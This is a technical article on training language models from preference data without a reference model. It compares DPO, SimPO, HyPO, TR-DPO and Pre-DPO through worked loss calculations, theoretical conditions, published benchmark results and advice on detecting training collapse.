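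The Cerebras documentation also notes that the reference drops out as β approaches zero, which is a different way of removing it. With a tiny β, every score difference is close to zero and every error weight is close to 0.5. DPO and the plain loss then make nearly the same updates, but neither gives extra weight to badly ranked pairs.

### One update by hand

Suppose the policy gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −40 and the rejected one −35, and β is 0.1. The rejected response is then about 148 (e^5) times as probable as the chosen one. The score difference is 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so the policy predicts a 0.378 probability that a person prefers the chosen response. The loss is log(1 + e^0.5) = 0.974, and the error weight is σ(0.5) = 0.622.

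A gradient step then moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(−d) [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

where the factor in front is 0.1 × 0.622, or 0.0622. With β = 1, the score difference would be −5 and the factor 0.993, making the update about 16 times as large.

At the start of DPO training, the policy and the reference are usually the same model, so every pair has a score difference of zero, a loss of 0.693 and an error weight of 0.5. The plain loss, which has no reference, initially gives more weight to pairs whose chosen response is less probable than the rejected one, often because it is longer. If the chosen response has 100 extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1, the score difference is about −10 and the error weight is almost 1.

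Rafailov and colleagues also tested unlikelihood training, which raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without an error weight. On summarization, it produced text that repeated the word "when" over and over. They attributed the repetition to lowering likelihoods without limit.

The table shows some places where further training could take the pair.

| Chosen log-likelihood | Rejected log-likelihood | Score difference | Loss | Error weight |
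|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −35 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| −39 | −36 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| −41 | −38 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| −60 | −80 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The second and third rows have the same loss, although the chosen response has become more probable in one and less probable in the other. In the last row the loss is very low, but the chosen response is about 500 million times less probable than when training began.

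### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Such a fall can happen because responses share parameters. For example, a policy might have one parameter, θ, and three possible responses, each with a probability proportional to e^(θ × its number of exclamation marks). The chosen response has two exclamation marks, the rejected one has three, and a third response, which nobody has compared with the others, has none.

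At θ = 0, each response has a probability of one third. Training on the pair lowers θ. By θ = −1, the chosen response has fallen to 11% and the rejected one to 4%, while the third has risen to 84%. With β = 1, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.313. The policy now gives higher probability to responses with fewer exclamation marks, which fits the label but moves most of the probability to a response nobody judged.

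A sufficiently small gradient step avoids such a fall if

‖g_w‖² > g_w·g_l

where g_w and g_l are again the gradients of the two scores. Bareilles and colleagues proved this for a broad class of losses that depend only on score differences, which includes the plain loss. In the exclamation-mark example at θ = 0, g_w is 1/3 and g_l is 4/3, so the left side is 1/9, the right side is 4/9 and the condition fails.

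When a model's scores are not log-probabilities, raising a response's score may not raise its probability, because other responses' scores may rise more. Bareilles and colleagues therefore give a stronger condition, under which the chosen response's score rises relative to that of every other possible response. The plain loss doesn't need this condition because its score is β times the log-likelihood, so the two always rise together.

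Bareilles and colleagues also studied fully trained models, using comparisons that record how strongly someone prefers a response. Slightly strengthening one preference is certain to raise the preferred response's score and lower the other's if, roughly, a push on any response's score moves that score at least as much as it moves any other. This has to hold across all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 responses of just ten tokens. They consider it highly unlikely that a language model would meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the preferred response's score doesn't have to fall when the condition isn't met.

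The paper proves that the problem disappears if each response has its own freely adjustable score, because the preferred response then always gains on every other. A language model can't adjust scores independently because its responses share parameters. In the paper's Llama tests, the base models tended to behave more as expected than the instruction-tuned ones, but the pattern was far from consistent.

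Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* notes that DPO typically widens the gap by making the rejected response less likely. The loss curve can't show whether this is happening or whether the chosen response is becoming less likely too, so logging the two log-likelihoods separately is useful. Some methods add an imitation term to keep the chosen response's likelihood from falling.

### What the loss would reach with unlimited data

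Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with true rewards r, the comparisons link all possible responses, and the policy can represent any distribution. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when every predicted preference rate equals the true one. Every score difference must then equal the corresponding reward difference:

β log π(y|x) − β log π(y′|x) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

So log π(y|x) is r(x, y)/β plus a constant for the prompt. Since the probabilities must sum to 1,

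π(y|x) = e^(r(x,y)/β) / Σ e^(r(x,y)/β)

The starting model does not appear in this formula, so it has no effect on the optimum, but it influences the result if training stops early. DPO's optimum has the same form, with each term multiplied by π_ref(y|x).

The difference appears even with three responses. In this invented example, β is 1, and two responses answer a question about the bakery's closing time clearly while the third is garbled. People prefer each clear answer to the garbled one 88% of the time.

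| Response | Reward | Starting model | DPO's optimum | Plain loss's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At noon | 2 | 60% | 60.5% | 46.8% |
| At twelve | 2 | 39% | 39.3% | 46.8% |
| Noon at | 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 6.3% |

The plain loss makes the garbled answer about six times as probable as it was in the starting model, although most people reject it. The starting model had learned from ordinary text that such phrases are rare, and the plain loss's optimum discards that information. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces the garbled answer's probability to 0.9%, but a real model has many more than one bad response to suppress.

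### Why this optimum favours long responses

At the optimum, the total probability of all strings of a given length is proportional to their number times their average value of e^(r/β). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of strings by 50,000. To offset this, the reward would have to fall by β ln 50,000, or about 10.8β, per token.

At β = 0.1, that is 1.08 per token. People would have to prefer the shorter of two responses about 75% of the time when they differ by one token, and almost always when they differ by ten. Nothing suggests that people dislike length that much. If rewards have a lower limit and responses have no maximum length, the sum in the formula is infinite and the optimum does not exist.

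Most of these strings are gibberish, but excluding them doesn't remove the effect. If only 20 next tokens were sensible at each point in a response, the reward would still have to fall by about 3β per token.

Picking the most probable token at each step would not reliably avoid long responses either. An ordinary token's probability covers every response that continues from it, while the end token's probability covers only the response that stops there. A policy at this optimum could therefore keep writing even when the response that stops now has the highest reward.

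DPO's optimum has this problem to a lesser degree, because the reference's probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to its chance of producing that length, which is at most 1. High rewards can still shift DPO towards longer responses, but it doesn't favor them just because there are more long strings.

This derivation describes the optimum, but real training stops long before reaching it. For example, Yuan and colleagues started from fluent models and trained for a single pass over the data, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶ or less. Preference datasets also contain little random gibberish, so training on them doesn't directly push the model towards producing it.

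In a short run, the response lengths in the dataset probably matter more. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that removing length normalisation from their method led to longer, lower-quality text. Their explanation is that when the chosen response is longer, training has to inflate the probability of long sequences to rank it first.

### Settings that give back the plain loss

Several published methods become the plain loss, or a loss of the same form, when a developer removes their additions. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) adds an imitation term. Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), from Yuan and colleagues, ignores the reference model on pairs where that model favours the rejected response. (Raheja and Pochhi describe a different method also called HyPO.) REFA-Dynamic, from *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024), compares groups of responses and penalises ending a response early.

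| Method | Settings | Match with the plain loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reference margin of 0 on every pair | Exact |
| CPO | Imitation term's weight λ = 0 | Exact |
| SimPO | Target margin γ = 0 | Form only, because it divides each log-likelihood by length |
| HyPO | Threshold γ = 0 and extra margin h = 0 | Exact on pairs with a reference margin of 0 or less; DPO on the rest |
| REFA-Dynamic | One chosen and one rejected response, γ = 1, early-ending penalty λ = 0 | Form only, because it divides each log-likelihood by length |

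γ has a different meaning in each of the last three rows. In REFA-Dynamic it multiplies the rejected response's term inside the logarithm, which for a single pair is the same as subtracting ln γ from the score difference, so γ has no effect when it is 1, not 0. Gupta and colleagues also describe a version without length normalisation. With one response on each side, that version matches the plain loss exactly when γ is 1 and α, the weight on reward ratings, is 0.

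The main HyPO experiments did not use the plain loss on any pair, because they set the extra margin h to 10.

Dividing by length can reverse the ranking of a pair. Suppose the chosen response has a log-likelihood of −40 and 40 tokens, and the rejected one has a log-likelihood of −35 and 25 tokens. Their averages per token are −1.0 and −1.4. The pair is misranked under the plain loss, so its error weight is above 0.5. Under SimPO with no target margin, the pair is correctly ranked and its weight is below 0.5. If both responses had n tokens, the two losses would be identical when SimPO's β was n times the plain loss's β.

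## Deciding whether to keep a reference model

A developer who drops the reference model saves some computing and trains the policy on the probabilities it will use when it generates text, but the loss no longer refers to the starting model. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this is worthwhile, partly because few of them remove the reference without also changing something else.

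### Pairs that DPO stops correcting too early

DPO scores a pair by how far the policy has moved from the reference, so its loss can be low while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1 and the reference's log-probability margin is −3, so the reference favours the rejected response. Training has narrowed the policy's margin to −1. DPO's score difference is then −1 − (−3) = 2 and its error weight is σ(−2), or 0.119, but the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one.

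On the same pair, the plain loss has a score difference of −1 and an error weight of 0.731, about six times as large. Its weight drops to 0.119 only when the chosen response is 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one.

Negative reference margins are common. Yuan and colleagues used three versions of Llama-3-8B to compute the margin for each of the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback's training set. Even the strongest version, which they had already trained on preferences with SimPO, ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly.

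Response length explains some of the cases where the chosen response had the lower log-likelihood, because the researchers compared log-likelihoods of whole responses. It doesn't explain all of them. Meng and colleagues compared average log-likelihoods per token after DPO training, and the chosen response still had the lower average in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's own score ranked correctly.

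Whether a wrong ranking is a fault depends on the goal. Suppose 60% of people prefer the chosen response, β is 0.1, and the reference model's log-probability margin (chosen minus rejected) is −10. DPO's optimum raises the margin by ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1, or about 4, to −6, so the policy still ranks the rejected response higher. This is right for someone who wants to balance reward against a KL penalty, because a weak preference should not overturn a strong prior. The case for removing the reference model is stronger when people clearly prefer the chosen response and the reference model ranks it lower.

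### What a reference costs

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) says that a reference model doubles memory use and the number of forward passes. The measured savings from removing it are smaller. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took roughly 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than an ordinary DPO implementation.

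A rough count gives similar figures. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so a training step without the reference takes about as much as three. The reference adds a fourth, so removing it saves at most about a quarter of the compute. The policy typically needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, while a frozen reference needs only 2.

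Saving memory and computation is a fairly weak reason to drop the reference model, because a developer can get most of the savings while keeping it. A frozen reference always gives the same log-likelihoods for the same responses, so the developer can compute them once, store two numbers per record and unload the model before training starts. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that separating the reference's forward passes would make DPO as memory-efficient as SimPO, although this was not standard practice. The developer can also reuse the stored numbers in every later run on the same data, which helps when tuning β or the learning rate.

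### A guarantee that covers both choices

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analysed both options in one framework. They replaced the reference with a base policy μ that the developer can choose freely. It can be any positive function of the prompt and response, and its values need not sum to 1. Training minimises the average of ℓ(z), where ℓ is some loss curve and

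z = log(π(y_w|x) / μ(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / μ(y_l|x))

With the logistic curve ℓ(z) = −log σ(βz), the framework gives DPO when μ is the reference model and the plain loss when μ is 1 everywhere. SimPO does not fit the framework because it divides each response's log-probability by the response's length.

The analysis compares the trained policy π with a target policy π*, which gives every pair the value of z that minimises the expected loss over people's possible answers. It assumes that π* is among the policies the training could produce. The result is an upper bound on the KL divergence from π* to π, averaged over prompts. The leading term in the proof is proportional to

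√(Cε / c)

Here ε is the amount by which the trained policy's expected loss exceeds the target's, c measures curvature and C measures coverage.

Curvature is how sharply the loss rises as z moves away from its best value. Where the curve is nearly flat, a policy can have almost the lowest possible loss and still be far from the target. The logistic curve flattens quickly, with its second derivative in the score difference falling from 0.25 at zero to about 0.0025 at 6. A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so its bound does not weaken in this way.

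Coverage, C, compares the policy's errors on responses that the target policy would write with its errors on responses in the dataset. C is small when the two kinds of response are alike and large when the target would often write responses that the dataset rarely contains. When C is large, a low loss on the dataset is weak evidence about the text the policy will produce. One sufficient value for C is the largest ratio of the target's probability for a response to the data source's probability for the same response. If the target writes a response 20% of the time and the data source writes it 1% of the time, the ratio for that response is 20.

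The base policy μ determines the target policy π*, though it does not appear directly in the bound. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, π* is DPO's optimum when μ is the reference and the plain loss's optimum when μ is 1. In the bakery example, the plain loss's optimum made the garbled answer more probable. A developer who drops the reference therefore keeps the same form of guarantee, but for approaching a worse policy.

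Early stopping partly substitutes for a reference model. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a limit on which policies training can reach, since the parameters stay close to their initial values.

### The summarization experiment

They tested the theory on the Reddit summarization task, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters, first fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They trained four versions, pairing either the logistic loss or the squared loss, (βz − 1)², with either the reference model or μ = 1. They tried each version with β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The logistic loss did best at 0.1, while the squared loss was insensitive to β, and they reported it at 0.5. At regular intervals, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the policy's summaries with those of the fine-tuned model it had started from.

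| Loss curve | Base policy | Average z at the end | Curvature there | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Reference (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 | Peaks near 2,000 steps, then collapses |
| Logistic | None (plain loss) | 72.9 | 0.00068 | Peaks near 2,000 steps, then collapses |
| Squared | Reference (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 | Stays near its peak; best overall |
| Squared | None | 4.9 | 2.0 | Stays near its peak, slightly lower |

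An average z of 73 is far too large for any plausible preference. At β = 0.1, it corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.9% for the chosen summary. If 90% of people preferred that summary, the best z would be only (ln 9)/0.1, or about 22.

The log-likelihoods of both summaries fell steeply in the two logistic runs. The rejected summary's fell faster, so the loss kept approaching zero while the policy became less likely to write either summary. Under the squared loss, both log-likelihoods fell only mildly. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the steep fall caused the collapse in quality. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not test it by keeping the log-likelihoods from falling.

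The results on whether to keep a reference are less one-sided than the theory might suggest. With the squared loss, the reference gave a small but consistent advantage. With the logistic loss, the two versions did about equally well against the starting model. In a direct comparison, the judge slightly favored the reference-free version early on and clearly favored DPO after about 5,000 steps, but by then both were writing bad summaries. With the logistic loss, a developer who stopped training at the peak would have lost nothing by leaving the reference out. These results come from one small model on one task, with another language model as the judge.

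### Evidence of drift in other experiments

The survey cites work by Yixin Liu and others in which removing the KL constraint led to severe degeneration, with the policy assigning extreme probabilities. Meng and colleagues did not see this with SimPO. The trained policy's KL divergence from the starting model stayed reasonably small on held-out chosen responses, which they attributed to a low learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models. But they warned that a policy trained without a reference could, in principle, reach a low loss and still degenerate.

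Drift may also show up as lost skills. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Mistral model solved 41.8% of them after DPO and 36.6% after SimPO, while a Llama-3 model solved 55.5% after DPO and 53.0% after SimPO. On a science test, ARC-Challenge, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that a Mistral model was less accurate after SimPO (45.4%) than after DPO (47.1%), and more overconfident.

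SimPO often leads on chat benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those from GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. By that measure, the same Mistral model scored 32.1% after SimPO and 26.8% after DPO.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reference model, because SimPO also divides the log-probability by response length and adds a target margin. Results from Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, suggest that length matters a good deal. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original UltraFeedback responses, SimPO was well ahead of DPO. In those pairs, the shorter response was on average 46.5% shorter than the longer one. When they generated new pairs from the model itself, the average difference fell to 22.4% and DPO was slightly ahead. They suggest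 that SimPO's length normalisation has less to correct when the responses are closer in length. The starting models also differed, so this is only weak evidence that length explains the change.

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) found that DPO with one reference beat nearly every scheme for combining several, almost regardless of which model served as the reference. The paper proposes that the reference mainly keeps text grammatical and regular, while the preference data supply most of the training signal. If so, a developer need not search hard for the ideal reference, but this does not show that the reference can be dropped altogether.

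### Clipping the reference margin

HyPO, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, keeps the reference only where it agrees with the label. Its basic loss is

−log σ(β[(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)) − max(0, m)])

where m is the reference margin. A negative margin counts as zero, which leaves the plain loss, so the pair in the earlier example gets an error weight of 0.731 instead of 0.119.

Clipping changes the optimum as well as the speed of training. Suppose people prefer responses A and B equally often, β = 1, and the reference log-likelihood is 3 higher for A than for B. DPO leaves the policy's log-likelihood difference at 3 because the labels are evenly split. The plain loss moves it to 0. HyPO subtracts 3 from the difference in records where A is chosen and subtracts nothing in records where B is chosen, so the difference settles at 1.5.

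In the cleanest test, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and with basic HyPO, using the same starting checkpoint and identical settings. The agreement rate is the share of held-out pairs where the policy gives the chosen response a higher log-likelihood than the rejected one.

| Measure | DPO | Basic HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 24.3% | 28.8% |
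| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 21.9% | 28.5% |

HyPO won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons. Its larger gain on the raw win rate may mean that some of the improvement came from longer responses. This is plausible because clipping adds weight to pairs whose chosen response is less probable, and those responses are often longer.

HyPO's headline score of 34.7% on the length-controlled measure comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained reference and an extra margin. Without the extra margin it scores 33.2%, and without the SimPO-trained reference 29.3%, so that reference contributes about as much as the clipping does. Basic HyPO also scores lower than SimPO, which scored 30.7% in the same paper.

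HyPO may amplify severe label noise, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. When the reference model ranks a pair correctly but the label is wrong, DPO's weight on the pair falls once the policy has moved some way towards the label, while HyPO keeps training the policy towards the wrong label.

### Updating the reference during training

TR-DPO updates the reference model from the policy during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to do this in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. A soft update replaces the reference's parameters after every step with α times the policy's parameters plus (1 − α) times the reference's. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. If α = 0, or the policy is never copied, the reference stays fixed and the method is ordinary DPO.

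Their reasoning also starts from the curvature of the loss. DPO's loss flattens as the score difference grows, and they suggest that if both responses have begun losing probability, the fall then becomes hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference resets every score difference to zero, where the curvature is highest.

They first tested this by training a tiny network on a single preference pair. Over 100 runs, DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair, whereas both forms of TR-DPO lowered the probability of such sequences and raised that of the chosen one. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, choosing β so that DPO and TR-DPO ended equally far from the starting model. The log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses fell under both methods, but they fell less under TR-DPO, and GPT-4 rated its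 responses higher. TR-DPO did better even though it gave rejected responses more probability than DPO did, which suggests that keeping probability from moving to text outside the preference data matters more than making rejected responses less likely.

For Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates, and 27.7% with hard updates. For the instruction-tuned version, the corresponding rates were 40.3%, 43.5%, and 42.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figures from Meng and colleagues instead of rerunning DPO, so part of the gap could come from differences in setup. Yuan and colleagues ran both and found gains of 7.5 points on Llama-3-8B and 2.3 on Mistral-7B.

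The update schedule has to be chosen carefully. Pythia did well when the policy was copied into the reference every 512 steps, but with a copy every 64 steps it lost to DPO in 51% of comparisons and won 30%. The Llama experiments used a copy every 32 steps. Training became unstable with α = 0.9 or with copies less than 16 steps apart. If the reference always equalled the policy, every pair would have an error weight of 0.5, which amounts to unlikelihood training and risks the same degenerate text. A moving reference also has to stay in memory, because stored log-likelihoods would go out of date. Training took only 3 to 4% longer than with DPO.

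GAPO, a method from Cho and colleagues, builds a new comparison model for every batch. It shifts a copy of the current policy slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average score difference, then gives less weight to pairs whose own difference drops sharply under the shift. On the Mistral model, GAPO reached 35.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 40.3% on GSM8K, recovering most of what SimPO had lost in mathematics. When the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels at random, the flipped pairs had weights 16.9% lower on average than the correct pairs by the end of the first epoch. Each GAPO step takes about twice as long as a SimPO step, but training SimPO for two epochs raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only to 33.0%.

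### Using a trained policy as the reference

Pan and colleagues see the reference as a way to weight pairs. DPO's error weight is σ(β(m − Δ)), where m is the reference margin and Δ is the policy's own difference, so a pair counts for more when the reference ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Ordinary DPO gets no benefit from this weighting at the start of training, because every pair then has a weight of 0.5.

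Pre-DPO trains in two rounds. The first trains a policy with DPO or SimPO. The second starts again from the original model and runs DPO on the same data, with the first round's policy as the reference. Suppose β is 0.1 and the first round raised the log-likelihood difference for one pair by 20. That pair begins the second round with a weight of 0.88. A pair whose difference didn't change begins at 0.5, and one whose difference fell by 20 begins at 0.12. The second round therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model learned in the first. It is likely to give less weight to mislabeled pairs, but also to correctly labeled pairs that are hard to learn.

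The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The average gain is 2.5 points. Two rounds require twice as much training as one, so Pan and colleagues also trained DPO for two epochs on the Llama models. This gave 11.0% and 35.2%, below Pre-DPO's 12.5% and 39.3%. They did not report the same check for SimPO.

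The second round benefits most when the reference was trained on the same data. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into halves and ran Pre-DPO on each, with a reference trained on either the same half or the other one. On one half, the score rose from 11.6% to 13.9% with the matching reference and to 12.9% with the other. On the second half, neither reference changed the score by more than 0.2 points.

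Pre-DPO's reference no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point. The second round's optimum multiplies the first round's probabilities by e^(r/β), so it is further from the original model than the optimum of a first round with the same β. This reference therefore can't be relied on to preserve existing skills.

### Choosing, and watching for collapse

Keeping the reference model is the safer default when the starting model has skills worth protecting, such as mathematics, or when the preference data cover only a narrow range of prompts. It adds little compute if its log-likelihoods are already stored. Removing it makes more sense for a short run at a low learning rate on varied data, especially if the starting model often gives the rejected response a much higher probability even though people clearly prefer the other one. TR-DPO is worth trying when there is time to tune an update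 schedule, and Pre-DPO when there is time to train twice.

A developer using the logistic loss has to watch for collapse with or without a reference model. The training loss and the share of pairs ranked correctly are both poor warnings, because they can keep improving while the text gets worse. In the T5 runs, a pair at the final average difference had a loss of about 0.0007.

The chosen response's log-likelihood on held-out pairs is more informative. A mild decline is common even in runs that turn out well, but a steep decline that doesn't level off resembles the T5 collapse, particularly if the rejected response's log-likelihood is falling even faster. The average score difference is also worth plotting against the largest value that people's preferences could support. If no more than 90% of people would agree with a typical label, that value is about 2.2 (ln 9), and an average well above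 it means that the policy has become more confident than the data justify.

The most direct check is to generate responses to a fixed set of prompts every few hundred steps and have people or a judge model compare them with the starting model's. In the T5 experiment, this comparison located the peak near 2,000 steps. The same samples can be used to estimate the KL divergence from the starting model, even in a reference-free run, because the starting model can stay on disk until it is needed to score a checkpoint.

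## Correcting for length and requiring a margin

The plain reference-free loss scores a response by summing its token log-probabilities, so the score depends on the response's length as well as on how predictable its words are. DPO removes much of this length effect by subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood, which also falls with length. Dropping the reference model removes that correction, so SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides each log-likelihood by the response's length. It also requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

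### How a sum misranks long responses

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and the rejected one has 40 tokens with an average of −1.0. The sums are −80 and −40, so the rejected response scores much higher under the plain loss, even though the chosen response has the higher average.

With β = 0.1, the plain loss gives this pair a score difference of −4 and an error weight of 0.982. If people had preferred the short response instead, the difference would be 4 and the weight 0.018. The pair therefore gets about 55 times as much weight when the longer response is chosen, so preferences for the shorter response have little effect on training.

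Meng and colleagues found this pattern in a model they trained without the division. When the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, the model gave it a lower average log-likelihood. A model trained with the division gave the chosen response a higher average log-likelihood regardless of the difference in length.

### SimPO's loss and settings

Writing |y| for the number of tokens in a response, SimPO's loss is

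−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

With β = 2, the scores in the example are −1.6 and −2.0, a difference of 0.4. Subtracting a target margin of γ = 1 gives −0.6, so the loss is log(1 + e^0.6), or 1.04. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.51.

Meng and colleagues justify the average partly by saying it is close to how models generate text. Programs often use the average to rank candidates in beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the best ones. But most chatbots pick one token at a time, as did the models in the paper's AlpacaEval 2 tests. The stronger argument for the average is that it removes the length bias.

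The experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in two setups. In the Base setup, the researchers fine-tuned the raw model on UltraChat-200k, a set of conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. In the Instruct setup, they started from the released chat model and had it write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The reward model PairRM scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected responses. Training took one pass in batches of 128 pairs.

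The SimPO paper recommends a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, but some of its settings fall outside these ranges. The last row is a later run in which a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the responses.

| Setup | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
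| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 10⁻⁶ |

The ratio γ/β is easier to interpret than γ alone. It is how far the chosen response's average log-probability must exceed the rejected one's before the error weight drops to 0.5. For Mistral-Base, a typical chosen token has to be about 2.2 times (e^0.8) as probable as a typical rejected one. For Mistral-Instruct, it only has to be 1.13 times as probable.

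The learning rate matters at least as much. The Llama model in the last row reached a length-controlled win rate of 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2, but its accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. At half the learning rate, it scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 77.0% on GSM8K. Gemma-2-9B did not show this trade-off, and Meng and colleagues do not know why the two models differ.

### What the division does to each token

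Let d be the difference between the two normalised scores, before subtracting γ. The derivative of −log σ(d − γ) with respect to d is −σ(γ − d), which makes σ(γ − d) the error weight. By the chain rule, a gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(γ − d) [(1/|y_w|) ∇ log π(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

In the example, β times the error weight is 2 × 0.646, or 1.29. Dividing this by each response's length gives a weight of 0.013 for each of the chosen response's 100 tokens and 0.032 for each of the rejected response's 40 tokens. The two responses have equal total weight, so each token in the short one counts 2.5 times as much as a token in the long one. Under the plain loss, all tokens in the pair have the same weight, so the long response has 2.5 times the total weight of the short one.

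*TAB-PO* (2026) describes the effect of this imbalance when a model extracts records from documents. Without normalisation, an output with many records contributes more to the gradient than one with a single record because it has more tokens. The longer output does not necessarily contain harder decisions.

Dividing by length has side effects. If one wrong number spoils a 500-token answer, that token has a tenth of the weight it would have in a 50-token answer with the same error weight. Words that begin both responses cancel out under the plain loss, but under SimPO they cancel only if the responses are equally long. In the example, each shared token would get a weight of 0.013 − 0.032, or about −0.019, so training would make the opening less probable although nobody expressed a preference about it. If the chosen response were the shorter one, the opening would become more probable.

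*InSPO* (2025) advises leaving padding tokens out of both the sum and the count, and treating the two responses alike. Padding the 40-token response to 100 tokens and dividing by 100 would change its average from −1.0 to −0.4, which would rank it above the chosen response.

### Removing one change at a time

Meng and colleagues tested each change by removing it. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

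| Version | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| Without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| Without the margin (γ = 0) | 16.8 | 30.9 |

The margin raised the win rate by 4.7 points for Mistral-Base but only 1.2 for Mistral-Instruct. The second gain is too small to distinguish from noise, since the win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A small gain is also unsurprising in that setup, because the tuned margin was only 0.3.

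Removing the division did far more damage. Meng and colleagues attribute this to long, repetitive text, and the Mistral-Base model's responses became 26% longer. But the Mistral-Instruct model's responses became 6% shorter on the same benchmark, and its score fell even further, so length can't be the whole explanation. The scale of β may also have contributed. A β of 2 suits averages, but it is 200 times as strong when applied to the sum over a 200-token response. The paper describes removing the division for this test but doesn't mention choosing a new β.

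The researchers also measured the Spearman correlation between response length and average log-likelihood on held-out data. This correlation is 1 when both rank the responses in the same order and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. It was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which was close to the starting model's. DPO's reference model therefore corrects for length only partly. However, a lower correlation does not guarantee shorter responses. In the Mistral-Base setup, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's.

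Adding the same two changes to DPO gave mixed results. For Mistral-Base, dividing by length raised DPO from 15.1% to 21.0%, nearly SimPO's score, while adding the margin barely changed it, at 15.2%. For Mistral-Instruct, dividing by length lowered DPO from 26.8% to 21.7%, and adding the margin lowered it to 23.0%. Meng and colleagues point out that the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths in the Instruct data but not in the Base data. They also note that DPO's reference margin already acts as a target margin for each pair.

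### Why a larger margin eventually harms the text

A constant target margin γ, like the rating-based margins used for reward models, keeps the policy learning from pairs it already ranks correctly. As Meng and colleagues raised γ, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell.

A policy can meet a larger margin while making both the chosen and rejected responses less probable, and larger values of γ did lower the average log-likelihood of chosen responses. The lost probability goes to other text, which ranking accuracy does not measure.

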